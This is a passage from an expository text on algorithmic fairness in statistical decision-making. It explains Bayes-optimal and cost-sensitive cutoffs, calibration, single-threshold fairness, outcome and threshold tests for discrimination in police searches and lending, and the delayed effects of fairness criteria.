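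Removing race from the data altogether creates a different problem. According to Brown University's *Study shows a small change in dialysis mortality calculations could have big* (2026), Medicare officials stopped collecting some race and ethnicity information in July 2025. Medicare's mortality ratings for dialysis centres had adjusted for race and ethnicity, and without that adjustment thousands of centres could appear better or worse with no change in their care. Checking whether a model's scores are calibrated by race requires data on race, even if the model doesn't use race as an input.

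## Why the most accurate classifier applies a threshold to the probability

Suppose the recorded outcome is trustworthy and a decision-maker knows each person's true probability, p, but has to turn it into a yes or a no. To make as few mistakes as possible, they should flag everyone whose p is above a single cutoff.

### One person at a time

Flagging someone is a mistake if Y is 0, which has probability 1 − p. Not flagging them is a mistake if Y is 1, which has probability p. So flagging is the better choice when p is above one half, and the two choices are equally good when p is exactly one half.

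The expected number of mistakes in a population is the sum of each person's probability of being misclassified. If no constraint links one person's decision to another's, choosing the more likely outcome for each person minimizes this sum. Statisticians call this rule the *Bayes-optimal classifier*, and no other rule that uses the same features has a lower expected error.

Even the best rule makes mistakes. Its chance of being wrong about a person is the smaller of p and 1 − p, and the average of this chance over the population is the lowest error rate that the features allow. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact to estimate this minimum from the probabilities alone. In the worked example, the chance of a mistake is 0.2 for people with a score of 0.2 or 0.8 and 0.4 for people with a score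 of 0.4 or 0.6. Each group has 500 people of each kind, so the rule makes 100 + 200 = 300 mistakes per group. This gives the 70% accuracy found earlier, which no other rule could improve on.

### When the two mistakes have different costs

Accuracy counts every mistake equally, so anyone who maximises it assumes that a false positive is exactly as bad as a false negative, which is true of few real decisions.

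Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative. The expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP for flagging someone and p × C_FN for not flagging them. Flagging is at least as good when

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The cutoff depends only on the ratio between the loss from a false positive and the loss from a false negative, and it is one half when the two are equal. The usual reference for this rule is *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001). Many later works start from the rule, including *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025).

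Suppose that in the worked example a false negative costs 2 and a false positive costs 1. The cutoff falls to one third, so the rule now also flags the 500 people with a score of 0.4. For both groups together, the results are:

| | Cutoff 1/2 | Cutoff 1/3 |
|---|---|---|
| False positives | 300 | 600 |
| False negatives | 300 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 65% |
| Total cost | 900 | 800 |

The lower cutoff is less accurate but better when a false negative is this much more serious than a false positive. Chouldechova cited estimates that a false negative in criminal justice is from 2.6 to more than 15 times as serious as a false positive. Those estimates would put the cutoff between 28% and 6%, or lower. A court that took the higher estimates literally would detain most defendants.

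The cost of a mistake is the cost of the wrong decision minus the cost of the right one *for the same person*. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of a court that values preventing a crime at twice the cost of detaining someone. If detention costs 1 and a prevented crime is worth 2, detaining a harmless person has a net cost of 1. Releasing someone who reoffends also has a net cost of 1, because the court loses 2 but avoids the 1 that detention would have cost. Since the two net costs are equal, the right cutoff is 50%. Ignoring the cost of detaining someone who would have reoffended would wrongly give a cutoff of one third.

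Elkan found a related confusion in a widely used German credit dataset. Its published costs are 5 for lending to someone who defaults, 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 for either correct decision. But a refusal has the same effect on the bank's cash whoever the applicant is, so its cost should not depend on whether the applicant would have repaid. The table counts lost profit as a cost when the bank refuses a good customer, but doesn't count the profit when the bank accepts one. This makes the bank's total results wrong but doesn't change the cutoff. The bank should still refuse anyone whose chance of default is at least one sixth.

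Most training methods are designed to maximize accuracy, so they implicitly use a cutoff of one half. When one type of error is worse than the other, developers often adjust for this by changing the mix of the training data. For a cutoff of one third, they would discard half of the records with Y = 0. This doubles everyone's odds, so a true probability of one third is estimated as one half. Elkan recommends leaving the data unchanged and applying the right cutoff to the estimated probability. The same scores can then be used with a new cutoff if the relative severity of the errors changes.

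### A fixed number of places

Corbett-Davies and colleagues write the same problem in terms of benefits. In their version, detaining someone who would have committed a violent crime prevents one crime, and every detention costs c, measured in crimes prevented. The expected net benefit of detaining a person is then p − c. The decision-maker wants to make the population average of

D × (p − c)

as large as possible, and does so by setting D to 1 for everyone with p above c and to 0 for everyone below it. If c is one half, this is the same as maximising accuracy, because a person's chance of a wrong decision equals p − 2D(p − ½), and only the second part depends on the decision.

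Sometimes the limit is a number of places rather than a cost. A clinic may have 500 appointments, or a jail 500 beds. The goal is then to give the places to the people whose probabilities add up to the highest total. If someone with a place has a lower p than someone without one, swapping them raises the total. When no such swap remains, everyone with a place has at least as high a p as everyone without one, so the rule is again a single cutoff, set where the places run out. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that each value of c corresponds to exactly one share of people detained if the probabilities are spread smoothly, with no large group of people sharing the same one.

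With 500 places in the worked example, everyone with a score of 0.8 gets one, 400 people from group A and 100 from group B. With 750 places, 250 remain for the 500 people with a score of 0.6. Benger and Ligett (2026) show in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* that the best rule gives places to the highest scores first and uses a lottery only at the last score. A fair lottery would give about 150 of the remaining places to group A and 100 to group B. Any other way of choosing among these 500 people, even one that favoured group B, would produce the same expected total of 550 true positives. A decision-maker can therefore take group into account when breaking ties at the cutoff without losing accuracy.

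When resources are scarce, the cutoff can be higher than the harms of false positives and false negatives alone would justify. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) describes this situation in medicine, where limited capacity leaves some patients without treatment that would benefit them.

### The price of a different decision

The same reasoning gives the price of departing from the rule. Suppose the two mistakes cost the same, and a decision-maker makes the opposite choice for one person. That person's chance of a wrong decision rises from the smaller of p and 1 − p to the larger. The difference is |2p − 1|. So for any alternative rule,

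excess error = the average of |2p − 1| over the people whose decision changes, counting everyone else as zero.

This is an average over the whole population, not just the people affected. Audibert and Tsybakov (2007), in *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers*, use this formula to measure how far a trained classifier falls short of the best one. The formula holds for any departure from the best classifier, whether it comes from a poor model, prejudice or a deliberate attempt to equalise outcomes.

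Changing the decision for a person adds more expected mistakes the further their probability p is from the cutoff of 0.5. The chance of a mistake doesn't change at p = 0.5, but it rises by 0.2 at p = 0.4 and by 0.6 at p = 0.2. In the worked example, flagging the 300 people in group B with a score of 0.4 would add 60 expected mistakes, as would flagging 100 people with a score of 0.2.

Small movements of the cutoff therefore raise the error rate only slightly, while larger ones raise it much more. Suppose a population is spread evenly over all probabilities from 0 to 1. Lowering the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.45 changes the decision for 5% of people and raises their chance of error by an average of 0.05, so the overall error rate rises by a quarter of a percentage point. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.4 adds one point, and lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 adds four. Doubling the distance quadruples the increase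 because it doubles both the number of people affected and the average rise in their chance of error. When false positives and false negatives have different costs, changing the decision for a person with probability p adds an expected cost of (C_FP + C_FN) × |p − c|, which follows the same pattern around the new optimal cutoff c.

Decisions near the cutoff are still unreliable. A person with p = 0.5 has an even chance of a wrong decision under any rule, and under the most accurate rule everyone else has a lower chance. Changing a decision near the cutoff has little effect on expected accuracy because both choices are about equally likely to be wrong. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) notes that the standard approach has no third option, such as declining to decide and referring an uncertain case to a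 human reviewer.

The formula also implies that a model can make good decisions with imperfect probabilities. If every estimate is within 0.05 of the truth, only people whose true probabilities are within 0.05 of one half can be misplaced relative to the cutoff, and each adds at most 0.1 to the expected number of errors. If they make up 10% of the population, the error rate rises by at most one percentage point. Audibert and Tsybakov used this argument to disprove a common belief that estimating probabilities and then applying a cutoff is an inherently slow way to learn a classifier. When few people are near one half, the excess error can shrink faster than 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. *Minimax convergence rates of a binary plug-in type classification procedure* (2026) separates cases near one half from the rest in the same way, for data that consist of random paths over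 time.

### Deciding from a score

In practice nobody knows the true probabilities, and a decision-maker may have only a score. A rule that uses only the score cannot distinguish between people with the same score s. If the score is calibrated, flagging all of them is wrong for a fraction 1 − s, and flagging none is wrong for a fraction s. The earlier argument then applies with s in place of p, so the best such rule applies the same threshold to the score.

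Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, prove this for any costs. They also show that using a calibrated score this way never has a higher expected benefit than using the true probability. More generally, a finer score can't make the best available decision worse, because a decision-maker could ignore the extra detail. It helps when it shows that people with the same coarse score belong on different sides of the cutoff.

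Applying a cutoff of one half to the base-rate score from the last section, which gives everyone in group A 0.6 and everyone in group B 0.4, lowers accuracy from 70% to 60%. It flags all of group A, including 100 people with a true probability of 0.2 and 200 with 0.4. By the formula above, this adds 100 × 0.6 + 200 × 0.2 = 100 expected mistakes. Group B also has 100 extra expected mistakes, because no one in it is flagged, including people whose true probability is above one half. Together, these 200 mistakes account for the whole fall in accuracy.

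A coarse score may still give the same decisions as the full score at a particular cutoff. If a developer merged the scores of 0.6 and 0.8 into one label, "high", and the other two into "low", the decisions at a cutoff of one half would not change. But if a false positive became three times as bad as a false negative, the cutoff would rise to 0.75. The full score would then flag the 500 people at 0.8, while the merged score would flag nobody, because only 70% of the people labelled "high" have the outcome.

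*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes that a calibrated score lets users work out the new cutoff whenever costs change. If the cutoff is fixed, the score only has to be correct at the cutoff and put everyone else on the correct side of it.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues divide the total loss into two parts. Adjusting the scores can remove the part due to miscalibration, but not the part due to giving the same score to people with different true probabilities. They tested six language models on 14 datasets for detecting hate speech. A simple, decades-old method of recalibration improved decisions more than newer ones did. Further gains came mainly from methods that retrained part of the model or added a second one, which allowed them to separate texts with the same score. One of these methods took about ten million times as much computing time as the simple recalibration.

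The second kind of loss can also give people a reason to complain. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), a philosophical paper that defends calibration, accepts that a person may object to a calibrated tool if it exposes them to a higher risk of error than necessary.

### One cutoff on a miscalibrated score

If a score is miscalibrated for one group, applying the same cutoff to everyone's score means applying different cutoffs to their true probabilities. Suppose a developer's score is correct for group A but 0.2 too high for everyone in group B. A cutoff of 0.5 on this score is then a cutoff of 0.3 on the true probability in group B. It flags the 300 people in group B with a true probability of 0.4, but not the 200 people in group A who are just as likely to have the outcome. An official who openly used a lower cutoff for group B would get the same result, including the 60 extra mistakes.

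Broward County's COMPAS scores overstated women's risk, so applying a single cutoff to them would have held women to a stricter standard than men.

*Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Parity* (DiCiccio, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) describes an extreme version, in which a hypothetical lender's predicted probabilities of default are always below one half for men and above one half for women. No man has the same score as any woman, so comparing men's and women's default rates at each score can't reveal a problem, whatever the real rates are. With a cutoff of one half, the lender would refuse every woman and accept every man.

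Miscalibration doesn't always change decisions. If the score for group B were only 0.05 too high, the cutoff on the true probability would be 0.45 instead of 0.5. Nobody in the example has a true probability between 0.45 and 0.5, so every decision would stay the same. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that miscalibration causes a loss only where it moves people across the cutoff, and that the loss is proportional to the distance between those people's actual outcome rate and the right cutoff. In their experiments, standard measures of calibration error predicted poorly how much recalibration would improve decisions.

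There are two ways to correct a score that is wrong for one group. DiCiccio and colleagues replace each score with the outcome rate of people in that group with that score. A decision-maker can instead keep the scores and use a different cutoff for each group. In the example, a cutoff of 0.7 on group B's inflated score is the same as a cutoff of 0.5 on the true probability. As long as higher scores go with higher outcome rates within each group, both corrections lead to the same decisions. Different cutoffs on a score may therefore amount to one cutoff on the true probability, so an auditor cannot tell which standard a decision-maker is applying just by comparing the cutoffs.

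### Where group membership drops out

Group membership can affect the true probability p. Sharma and colleagues include it among the features, and the last section described cases where leaving it out makes predictions worse. But once p is known, the comparison between (1 − p) × C_FP and p × C_FN uses no other information about the person. Two people with a probability of 0.6 get the same decision even if they belong to different groups. Treating them alike minimises cost, but the claim that it is also *fair* needs a separate argument.

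The result depends on three conditions. The first is that the probabilities are correct. If their errors differ between groups, a single threshold on the score can lead to different decisions for people who have the same true probability but belong to different groups.

The second assumption is that each kind of mistake does the same harm in every case. Corbett-Davies and colleagues assume that all violent crimes are equally harmful and that detention does equal harm to every defendant, but they note that detaining the only carer of young children arguably does more. In Elkan's example of credit card fraud, the loss from a mistake depends on the size of the payment. The bank loses the full amount if it approves a fraudulent payment and earns 2% on a legitimate one. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20, and refusing a legitimate one costs $20 because it annoys the customer. With these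 figures, the bank should refuse a $10 payment if the chance of fraud is at least about 40%, but a $1,000 payment if it is at least about 4%. The best rule still compares a probability with a cutoff, but the cutoff varies from case to case.

If costs differ from person to person and the decision-maker knows them, each person's cutoff depends on their individual costs, so group membership is still irrelevant. It becomes relevant if costs differ by group in a way that individual facts do not capture. Corbett-Davies and Goel mention that detaining a black defendant might do more social harm than detaining a white one, which could justify a higher cutoff for black defendants even on purely utilitarian grounds.

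The third condition is that each decision can be judged separately. Requiring groups to have equal selection rates or error rates violates this condition, and the best rules under such a requirement generally use a different cutoff for each group. Effects on other people can also violate it. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest that lending more readily to minority applicants might eventually produce a more productive distribution of wealth, a benefit that does not appear in the profit or loss on any single loan. They also point out that universities try to choose a good class, not just good individuals. If the value of admitting one student depends on who else gets in, knowing every applicant's exact probability of success is not enough to choose the best class.

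## One threshold for everyone as a standard of fairness

Applying one cutoff to everyone's true probability minimises cost when the conditions in the last section hold. Some researchers claim that it also defines fairness. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (Biswas, Deshpande and colleagues, 2019) uses the strictest version, *single-threshold fairness*, under which decisions are fair if and only if they come from applying one cutoff to everyone's true probability, whatever their race, sex or other group. In the worked example, a cutoff of 0.5 meets this standard, and so would 0.3 or 0.7, if applied to both groups. Differences in selection rates and error rates between groups do not make a rule unfair under this definition, however large they are.

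### Becker's account of discrimination

The standard goes back to the economist Gary Becker, whose book *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957) describes employers and lenders who give up profit to avoid dealing with a certain group. Economists call this *taste-based discrimination*. Suppose that Y = 1 in the worked example means repaying a loan, and that a lender earns $100 on each repaid loan and loses $100 on each default. A lender who cares only about money lends to everyone with a probability above 0.5. A lender who dislikes dealing with group B wants a higher expected profit for doing so, and might lend to its members only if their probability is above 0.7. This lender turns away the 200 people in group B with a probability of 0.6, of whom 120 would have repaid and 80 would have defaulted. The prejudice therefore costs the lender $4,000 in profit.

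On this account, a decision-maker who uses different cutoffs for different groups discriminates, whatever the motive. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that Becker's definition of discrimination also covers people who turn a group away because they are "ignorant of their true efficiency". By that definition, the developer in the last section whose score was 0.2 too high for group B discriminates unintentionally.

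Economists distinguish this from *statistical discrimination*, where a decision-maker uses group membership to estimate the probability. For example, a car insurer might charge men more because they have more accidents. Statistical discrimination is compatible with a single cutoff on the true probability, but the law often forbids it. American police, for instance, may not normally use race to decide whom to search, even if doing so would make their searches more successful.

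### The outcome test and infra-marginality

Outsiders cannot see the cutoffs that a bank or police force uses, so researchers have to infer them. One method, the *benchmark test*, compares how often each group receives a decision. It fails when groups differ in risk, as in the worked example, where the same cutoff selects 70% of group A and 30% of group B.

Becker proposed looking instead at how the decisions turn out. If minority borrowers repay more often than white borrowers, the lender has probably accepted only exceptionally safe minority applicants. If searches of black drivers find drugs or weapons less often than searches of white drivers, officers have probably searched black drivers on weaker evidence. This *outcome test* became popular in studies of lending, hiring and policing.

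However, a cutoff applies to the marginal person, such as the least suspicious driver whom officers still search, while a success rate is an average over everyone beyond the cutoff, so two groups can have the same cutoff and different success rates. The legal scholar Ian Ayres analysed this problem, called *infra-marginality*, in 2002. In an example from Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel's *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016), white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and black drivers have either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers search everyone whose chance is at least 10%. Their searches succeed 75% of the time for white drivers and 50% for black drivers, so the outcome test wrongly indicates bias against black drivers.

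The same thing happens in the worked example. With a single cutoff of 0.5, 71.4% of the selected people in group A repay, compared with 66.7% in group B. Someone applying the outcome test would conclude that the lender held group A to a higher standard.

The benchmark and outcome tests can also agree and both be wrong. Simoiu and colleagues construct two situations with identical search and success rates. In both, police search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, and find contraband in 39% of the searches of red drivers and 44% of those of blue drivers. Both tests therefore indicate bias against red drivers. In one situation this is correct, because the cutoff is 30% for red drivers and 35% for blue drivers. In the other, the cutoff is 30% for red drivers but only 25% for blue drivers, so the bias is against blue drivers. The two situations differ in how widely risk varies among blue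 drivers, which search and success rates do not reveal.

In 2001, Knowles, Persico and Todd defended the outcome test with a model in which drivers respond to the police. Drivers who face frequent searches carry contraband less often, until everyone officers might search is equally likely to have it. The average rate of carrying contraband among searched drivers then equals the rate among those officers were only just willing to search, so the outcome test works. But as critics noted, this requires every driver to know how likely officers are to search them.

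### Estimating the cutoffs directly

Simoiu and colleagues' own solution is the *threshold test*, which estimates each group's cutoff and its distribution of risk together. They model a traffic stop in three steps:

1. The officer sees the driver's probability p of carrying contraband. This comes from a bell-like or skewed curve (a beta distribution) with its own average and spread for each race in each police department.
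2. The officer searches the driver if p is at or above the cutoff for that race in that department.
3. The search finds contraband with probability p.

The search rate is then the share of the curve above the cutoff, and the success rate is the average of p above it. Each combination of race and department has three unknowns (average, spread and cutoff) but only two observed rates, so four races and 100 departments give 1,200 unknowns and 800 observations. Simoiu and colleagues therefore assume that each average and each spread combines one effect of race and one effect of department. This reduces the unknowns to 606, made up of 206 numbers that describe all the curves and the 400 cutoffs.

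They applied the test to 4.5 million stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina from 2009 to 2014.

| Drivers | Stops | Search rate | Success rate | Estimated cutoff (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2,227,214 | 3.1% | 32% | 15% (14–16%) |
| Black | 1,810,608 | 5.4% | 29% | 7% (3–10%) |
| Hispanic | 384,186 | 4.1% | 19% | 6% (5–8%) |
| Asian | 67,508 | 1.7% | 26% | 13% (11–16%) |

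By these estimates, officers searched black and Hispanic drivers on about half the suspicion they required for white drivers. The outcome test would also have found bias against Asian drivers, but their estimated cutoff was close to that for white drivers. The benchmark and outcome tests gave conflicting results for black drivers in 42 of the 100 departments, whereas the estimated cutoff was lower for black drivers than for white drivers in nearly all 100.

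Raleigh was one of the conflicting cases. Police there searched 4% of black drivers and 2% of white drivers, and found contraband in 16% and 13% of those searches, respectively. The outcome test implies bias against white drivers, but the estimated cutoffs, 6% for black drivers and 9% for white drivers, imply the opposite. In the model, many more black drivers had a high probability of carrying contraband, which raised the success rate of searching them. This is consistent with the records, in which stops of black drivers were three times as likely to lead to a search because an officer had seen suspected contraband.

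The gap remained when Simoiu and colleagues split the data by year, time of day, age and sex. It also remained when they counted only searches that required probable cause, a stricter legal standard, though the cutoffs rose to 40% for white drivers, 8% for black drivers and 21% for Hispanic drivers. When they replaced race with the day of the week or the season, they found only small differences, as expected. But the records do not include the suspected offence. If officers suspected more serious crimes when they searched black and Hispanic drivers, a lower cutoff might be justified. *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (2017) applies the same test to stops across the United States.

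### Later tests

Goel helped to design the threshold test, but in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2024) object that its estimates are sensitive to the exact form of the model and that the data alone do not determine them. They propose returning to the benchmark and outcome tests and drawing a conclusion only when the two agree. Under this test, a lender discriminates against a group if it lends to that group less often and the group's borrowers repay more often.

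They prove that this conclusion is correct if one group makes up a steadily larger share of the people at each risk level as risk rises. Suppose that a lender does not hold group 1 to a higher cutoff than group 0. If group 1 has the higher base rate, the condition ensures that a common cutoff would select at least as large a share of group 1 as of group 0, and a lower cutoff for group 1 would select even more of it. The benchmark test then cannot indicate bias against group 1. If group 1 has the lower base rate, its members above a common cutoff repay no more often than those of group 0, and lowering group 1's cutoff can only reduce its repayment rate. The outcome test then cannot indicate bias against group 1. So both tests can indicate bias against group 1 only if the lender holds it to a higher cutoff.

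The worked example meets the condition, since group A makes up 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the people at the four scores. The combined test gives these results for three pairs of cutoffs:

| Cutoff for A, for B | Selected in A, in B | Repaid in A, in B | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 70%, 30% | 71.4%, 66.7% | none |
| 0.5, 0.7 | 70%, 10% | 71.4%, 80% | bias against B |
| 0.7, 0.5 | 40%, 30% | 80%, 66.7% | none |

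The test correctly finds no discrimination by the fair lender and detects the lender who discriminates against group B, but it misses the one who discriminates against group A. That lender sets a higher cutoff for group A, but group A's selection rate is still higher than group B's because its base rate is higher. In simulations, Gaebler and Goel found that the test misses more discrimination when base rates are further apart.

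Using 2.8 million California police stops from 2022, Gaebler and Goel found that 33 of 56 agencies discriminated against black people in deciding whom to search, and 32 against Hispanic people. Nearly all the other results were inconclusive. The ordinary outcome test would have implied that about a third of the agencies searched white people on weaker evidence than black people. The main doubt is whether the condition on risk holds in practice. It fails for the red and blue drivers above, a situation Simoiu and colleagues called "quite ordinary". Gaebler and Goel reply with estimates from lending, law school admissions, pretrial detention and police searches, where the condition holds approximately.

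*Testing for racial bias using inconsistent perceptions of race* (2024) offers another recent test, which compares searches of the same driver when officers perceive that person as Hispanic and when they perceive them as white. Its model allows perceived race to change both the officer's estimate of risk and the cutoff for a search, so it covers statistical as well as taste-based discrimination.

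Yuan and Ye (2026), in *The Cross-Context Threshold Test*, combine the threshold test with the older idea that officers find it harder to see a person's race after dark. When researchers run the threshold test separately on daylight and darkness stops, it can produce very different distributions of risk for the same group, which is implausible around twilight. Yuan and Ye require one distribution per group and a cutoff that is no higher in darkness than in daylight. In simulations, their version detected more of the biased police precincts, but the ordinary test estimated the cutoffs more accurately. The simulated data were built to meet both requirements, which favoured their version. In New York stop-and-frisk records from 2008 to 2012, their version also found racial disparities that the ordinary test missed.

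### Measuring the distance from a single threshold

The tests above ask whether a decision-maker used one cutoff or two. Biswas and colleagues instead measure how far a set of decisions is from a single cutoff. Fix a cutoff, and let f be each person's *single-threshold label*, which is 1 if their true probability p is above the cutoff and 0 otherwise. The measure, η, is the share of people whose actual decision D differs from f. (They call η the "degree of infra-marginality", although infra-marginality originally meant that averages can differ when the cutoff is the same.)

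Their theorem relates η to the error rate. Let δ be the average distance between p and f. Then, for any classifier,

error rate − δ ≤ η ≤ error rate + δ.

If D differs from f for some person, then either D differs from the outcome Y, or Y differs from f. So η is at most the error rate plus the share of people for whom Y differs from f. Likewise, if D differs from Y, then D differs from f or f differs from Y, so the error rate is at most η plus that same share. Y differs from f with probability 1 − p when f = 1 and with probability p when f = 0. In both cases this is the distance between p and f, whose average is δ, so the share equals δ.

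The worked example shows that the theorem guarantees little, although Biswas and colleagues conclude that high accuracy leads directly to a low η. The most accurate rule with equal FPR and equal FNR in both groups (derived in the next section) selects everyone in group A with a score of 0.8 and, by lottery, four in nine of those with 0.6. In group B it selects everyone with 0.6 or 0.8 and five in nine of those with 0.4. Both error rates are then one third in each group, so the overall error rate is also one third. Compared with a single cutoff of 0.5, about 167 people in group A are no longer selected and about 167 in group B are newly selected. The decision changes for about 333 of the 2,000 people, so η is 16.7%.

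Half the people are 0.2 away from their single-threshold label and half are 0.4 away, so δ is 0.30. With an error rate of 33.3%, the theorem guarantees only that η lies between 3.3% and 63.3%.

At a cutoff of one half, δ is the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach, because |p − f| is then the smaller of p and 1 − p. The range is always 2δ wide, so it is narrow only when outcomes are nearly predictable. It would be 10 percentage points wide if everyone had a probability of 0.05 or 0.95, and 50 points wide if people's probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1. Even for the most accurate classifier in the example, whose η is zero, the theorem allows any value up to 60%.

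The excess-error formula from the last section works better here. The equal-error rule raises the error rate by 3.3 points, and each changed decision raises the chance of a mistake by 0.2. Dividing 3.3% by 0.2 gives the exact share of decisions changed, 16.7%. The formula requires the true probabilities of the people affected, but so does computing δ.

The link between accuracy and η also depends on the cutoff. If a false negative is twice as bad as a false positive, the right cutoff is one third. The most accurate classifier would then decide wrongly about all 500 people with a score of 0.4, giving an η of 25%. η also does not distinguish between lost and gained selections. Under the equal-error rule, it is 16.7% in both groups, though one group loses selections and the other gains them.

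Biswas and colleagues tested the theorem on five simulated datasets and two real ones, using a training method with an adjustable weight on a group criterion. In one simulation, requiring more equal selection rates raised both the error rate and η by 8 to 10 points. In another, trying to equalise the groups' false discovery rates (the share of selected people with Y = 0) increased that rate in both groups. Biswas and colleagues also report an error rate of 30% for a dataset with δ = 0.38. This pair of figures looks wrong, because at their cutoff of one half no classifier can be expected to have an error rate below δ.

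The real datasets contained incomes and use of medical care. Nobody knows the true probabilities for these data, so Biswas and colleagues used a trained model's own estimates instead. This almost guarantees that an accurate model has a low η. They also removed education and race from the income data and compared the weaker models with estimates from the full data. Even then, η was lowest where the error rate was lowest.

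Adding a group criterion changed nearly half of the decisions in the income data and nearly 70% in the medical data. These changes probably came more from the training method than from the criteria. Only about 17% of people in the medical data were heavy users of care, so selecting nobody would have equalised the selection rates while probably changing far fewer decisions.

### The argument for one cutoff: equal risk deserves equal treatment

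η measures unfairness only if a single cutoff is the right standard. The case for a single cutoff has four premises, and the most basic is that people with the same risk should receive the same decision. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that a single cutoff holds everyone to the same standard, and that moving away from it means treating some low-risk people as high-risk and some high-risk people as low-risk. For example, the equal-error rule rejects about 167 people in group A who have a 60% chance of repaying and accepts about 167 in group B who have a 40% chance, which adds about 33 expected mistakes in each group.

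Biswas and colleagues add that correcting for one kind of group can harm another. If a hospital adjusts its queue to equalise outcomes by race, the very sick patients who lose their places may be women of the other race. A single cutoff on the true probability treats equally risky people alike whatever groups they belong to, including groups that nobody has checked.

One objection is that people can be alike in outcome as well as in risk. Two defendants who will not reoffend are alike in outcome, but in the worked example the chance of being flagged is 50% for such a defendant in group A and 16.7% for one in group B. Defenders of a single threshold answer that a judge can see risk but not the future, so only risk can guide the decision.

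They also argue that error rates are a poor guide to how well a group is doing. Suppose prosecutors begin to charge many people in group A with minor drug offences, and this brings 400 more harmless people before the court. All of them have very low scores, and the judge releases them. The FPR in group A would fall from 50% (200 in 400) to 25% (200 in 800), although the new policy has hurt the group and no decision about anyone else has changed.

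A deeper objection is that unequal risk may result from past injustice. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that past social and economic discrimination contributes to differences in reoffending. They reply that this does not make the estimates inaccurate, and that policymakers can try to reduce the differences without altering the scores. Their reply defends the scores' accuracy but does not address the complaint that an accurate score penalizes people for the effects of injustice they have already suffered.

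### The score captures the relevant risk

A single cutoff can treat equally risky people alike only if the decision-maker knows their risk. Earlier sections showed that withheld information and mismeasured outcomes can make risk estimates wrong. Estimates can also be wrong if a score was developed on people unlike those it is used to assess. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of the Ohio Risk Assessment System, which was based on 452 defendants in Ohio but came to be used by courts across the United States. If the link between criminal record and reoffending is different elsewhere, the same cutoff on this score may correspond to different true probabilities of reoffending in different places.

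Defenders see this as a reason to improve the score rather than give up the standard. The developers of the Public Safety Assessment, another pretrial tool, used 1.5 million cases from about 300 jurisdictions. Biswas and colleagues suggest making some decisions at random, for example by lending to a small fraction of all applicants, so that the data include outcomes for people the lender would normally refuse.

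Equalising error rates does not correct faulty records either, as noted in the first section. But this shows only that the alternative has the same problem. As long as nobody knows the true probabilities, a decision-maker cannot show that a single cutoff on a score meets the standard, and a critic would have difficulty proving otherwise.

### The costs are the same for everyone

Using a common cutoff also assumes, as discussed in the last section, that each kind of mistake is equally bad whoever suffers it. If detaining a single parent does one and a half times as much harm as detaining anyone else, because of the effect on the children, a cutoff of 50% for other defendants becomes 75% for single parents. A single parent with a 60% risk would then be released while another defendant with the same risk would be detained, and many people would think that fair.

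Corbett-Davies and Goel accept this example and reply, in effect, that the single cutoff should apply to the net benefit of detaining each person instead of to the risk. Gaebler and Goel show that their test still works, under similar conditions, when a lender ranks applicants by expected profit rather than by probability of repayment.

This reply keeps the idea of a common standard but makes violations harder to prove, because some difference in costs could account for almost any pair of cutoffs. It can also work against a disadvantaged group. Simoiu and colleagues note that an extra search may cost police less in a heavily patrolled neighbourhood, which could justify searching people there on weaker evidence. If those neighbourhoods are mostly black, this reasoning would excuse searching black people on weaker evidence, which the threshold test treats as discrimination.

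Defenders also argue that many costs and benefits fall within the same community. Victims of violent crime usually know the offender, so a community benefits when a court detains its dangerous members and suffers when the court detains harmless ones. If every group bears the costs of decisions about its own members and weighs them in the same way, the same cutoff is best for each group. Using a lower cutoff to detain members of one group then harms that group, while using a higher one exposes its members to more crime. The argument is weaker where outsiders bear much of the cost, as when a bank's shareholders lose money on a default.

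### The effects end with the decision

So far each decision has had only an immediate benefit or harm. But a loan can also help a borrower build a good credit record, or leave them with a default that makes the next loan harder to get. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) study what one round of such effects does to a disadvantaged group.

In their model, a borrower's credit score rises by a fixed amount after repayment and falls by a fixed amount after default. The scores of people who receive no loan stay the same on average. The effect on a group is the average change in score over all its members. They plot this against the share of the group that receives loans, and call the result the *outcome curve*. If a lender starts with the safest applicants, the group's average score rises at first, but each further borrower is riskier, so the curve flattens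 and then falls.

In the worked example, the bank's cutoff of 0.5 gives loans to 30% of group B. If the law requires equal selection rates and group B is a small enough part of the population, the bank will keep lending to 70% of group A and raise group B's rate to match. The effect on group B depends on how much repayment and default change a credit score:

| Share of group B receiving loans | Repayment +55 points, default −45 | Repayment +70 points, default −30 |
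|---|---|---|
| 30% (one cutoff) | +6.5 | +11 |
| 60% | +5 | +14 |
| 70% (group A's rate) | +2.5 | +13 |
| 100% | −5 | +10 |

When defaults do more damage, equal selection rates leave group B worse off than a single cutoff does. When they do less damage, group B gains from equal selection rates, but it would gain slightly more if the bank stopped at 60%.

Liu and colleagues prove that equal selection rates and equal true positive rates can each raise a group's average score, leave it unchanged or lower it, and that neither criterion is always better than the other. Equal true positive rates can lead a bank to lend less to the disadvantaged group than a single cutoff would. This happens if the single cutoff selects fewer people from that group but gives it the higher true positive rate, which can happen when inequality within the group is high.

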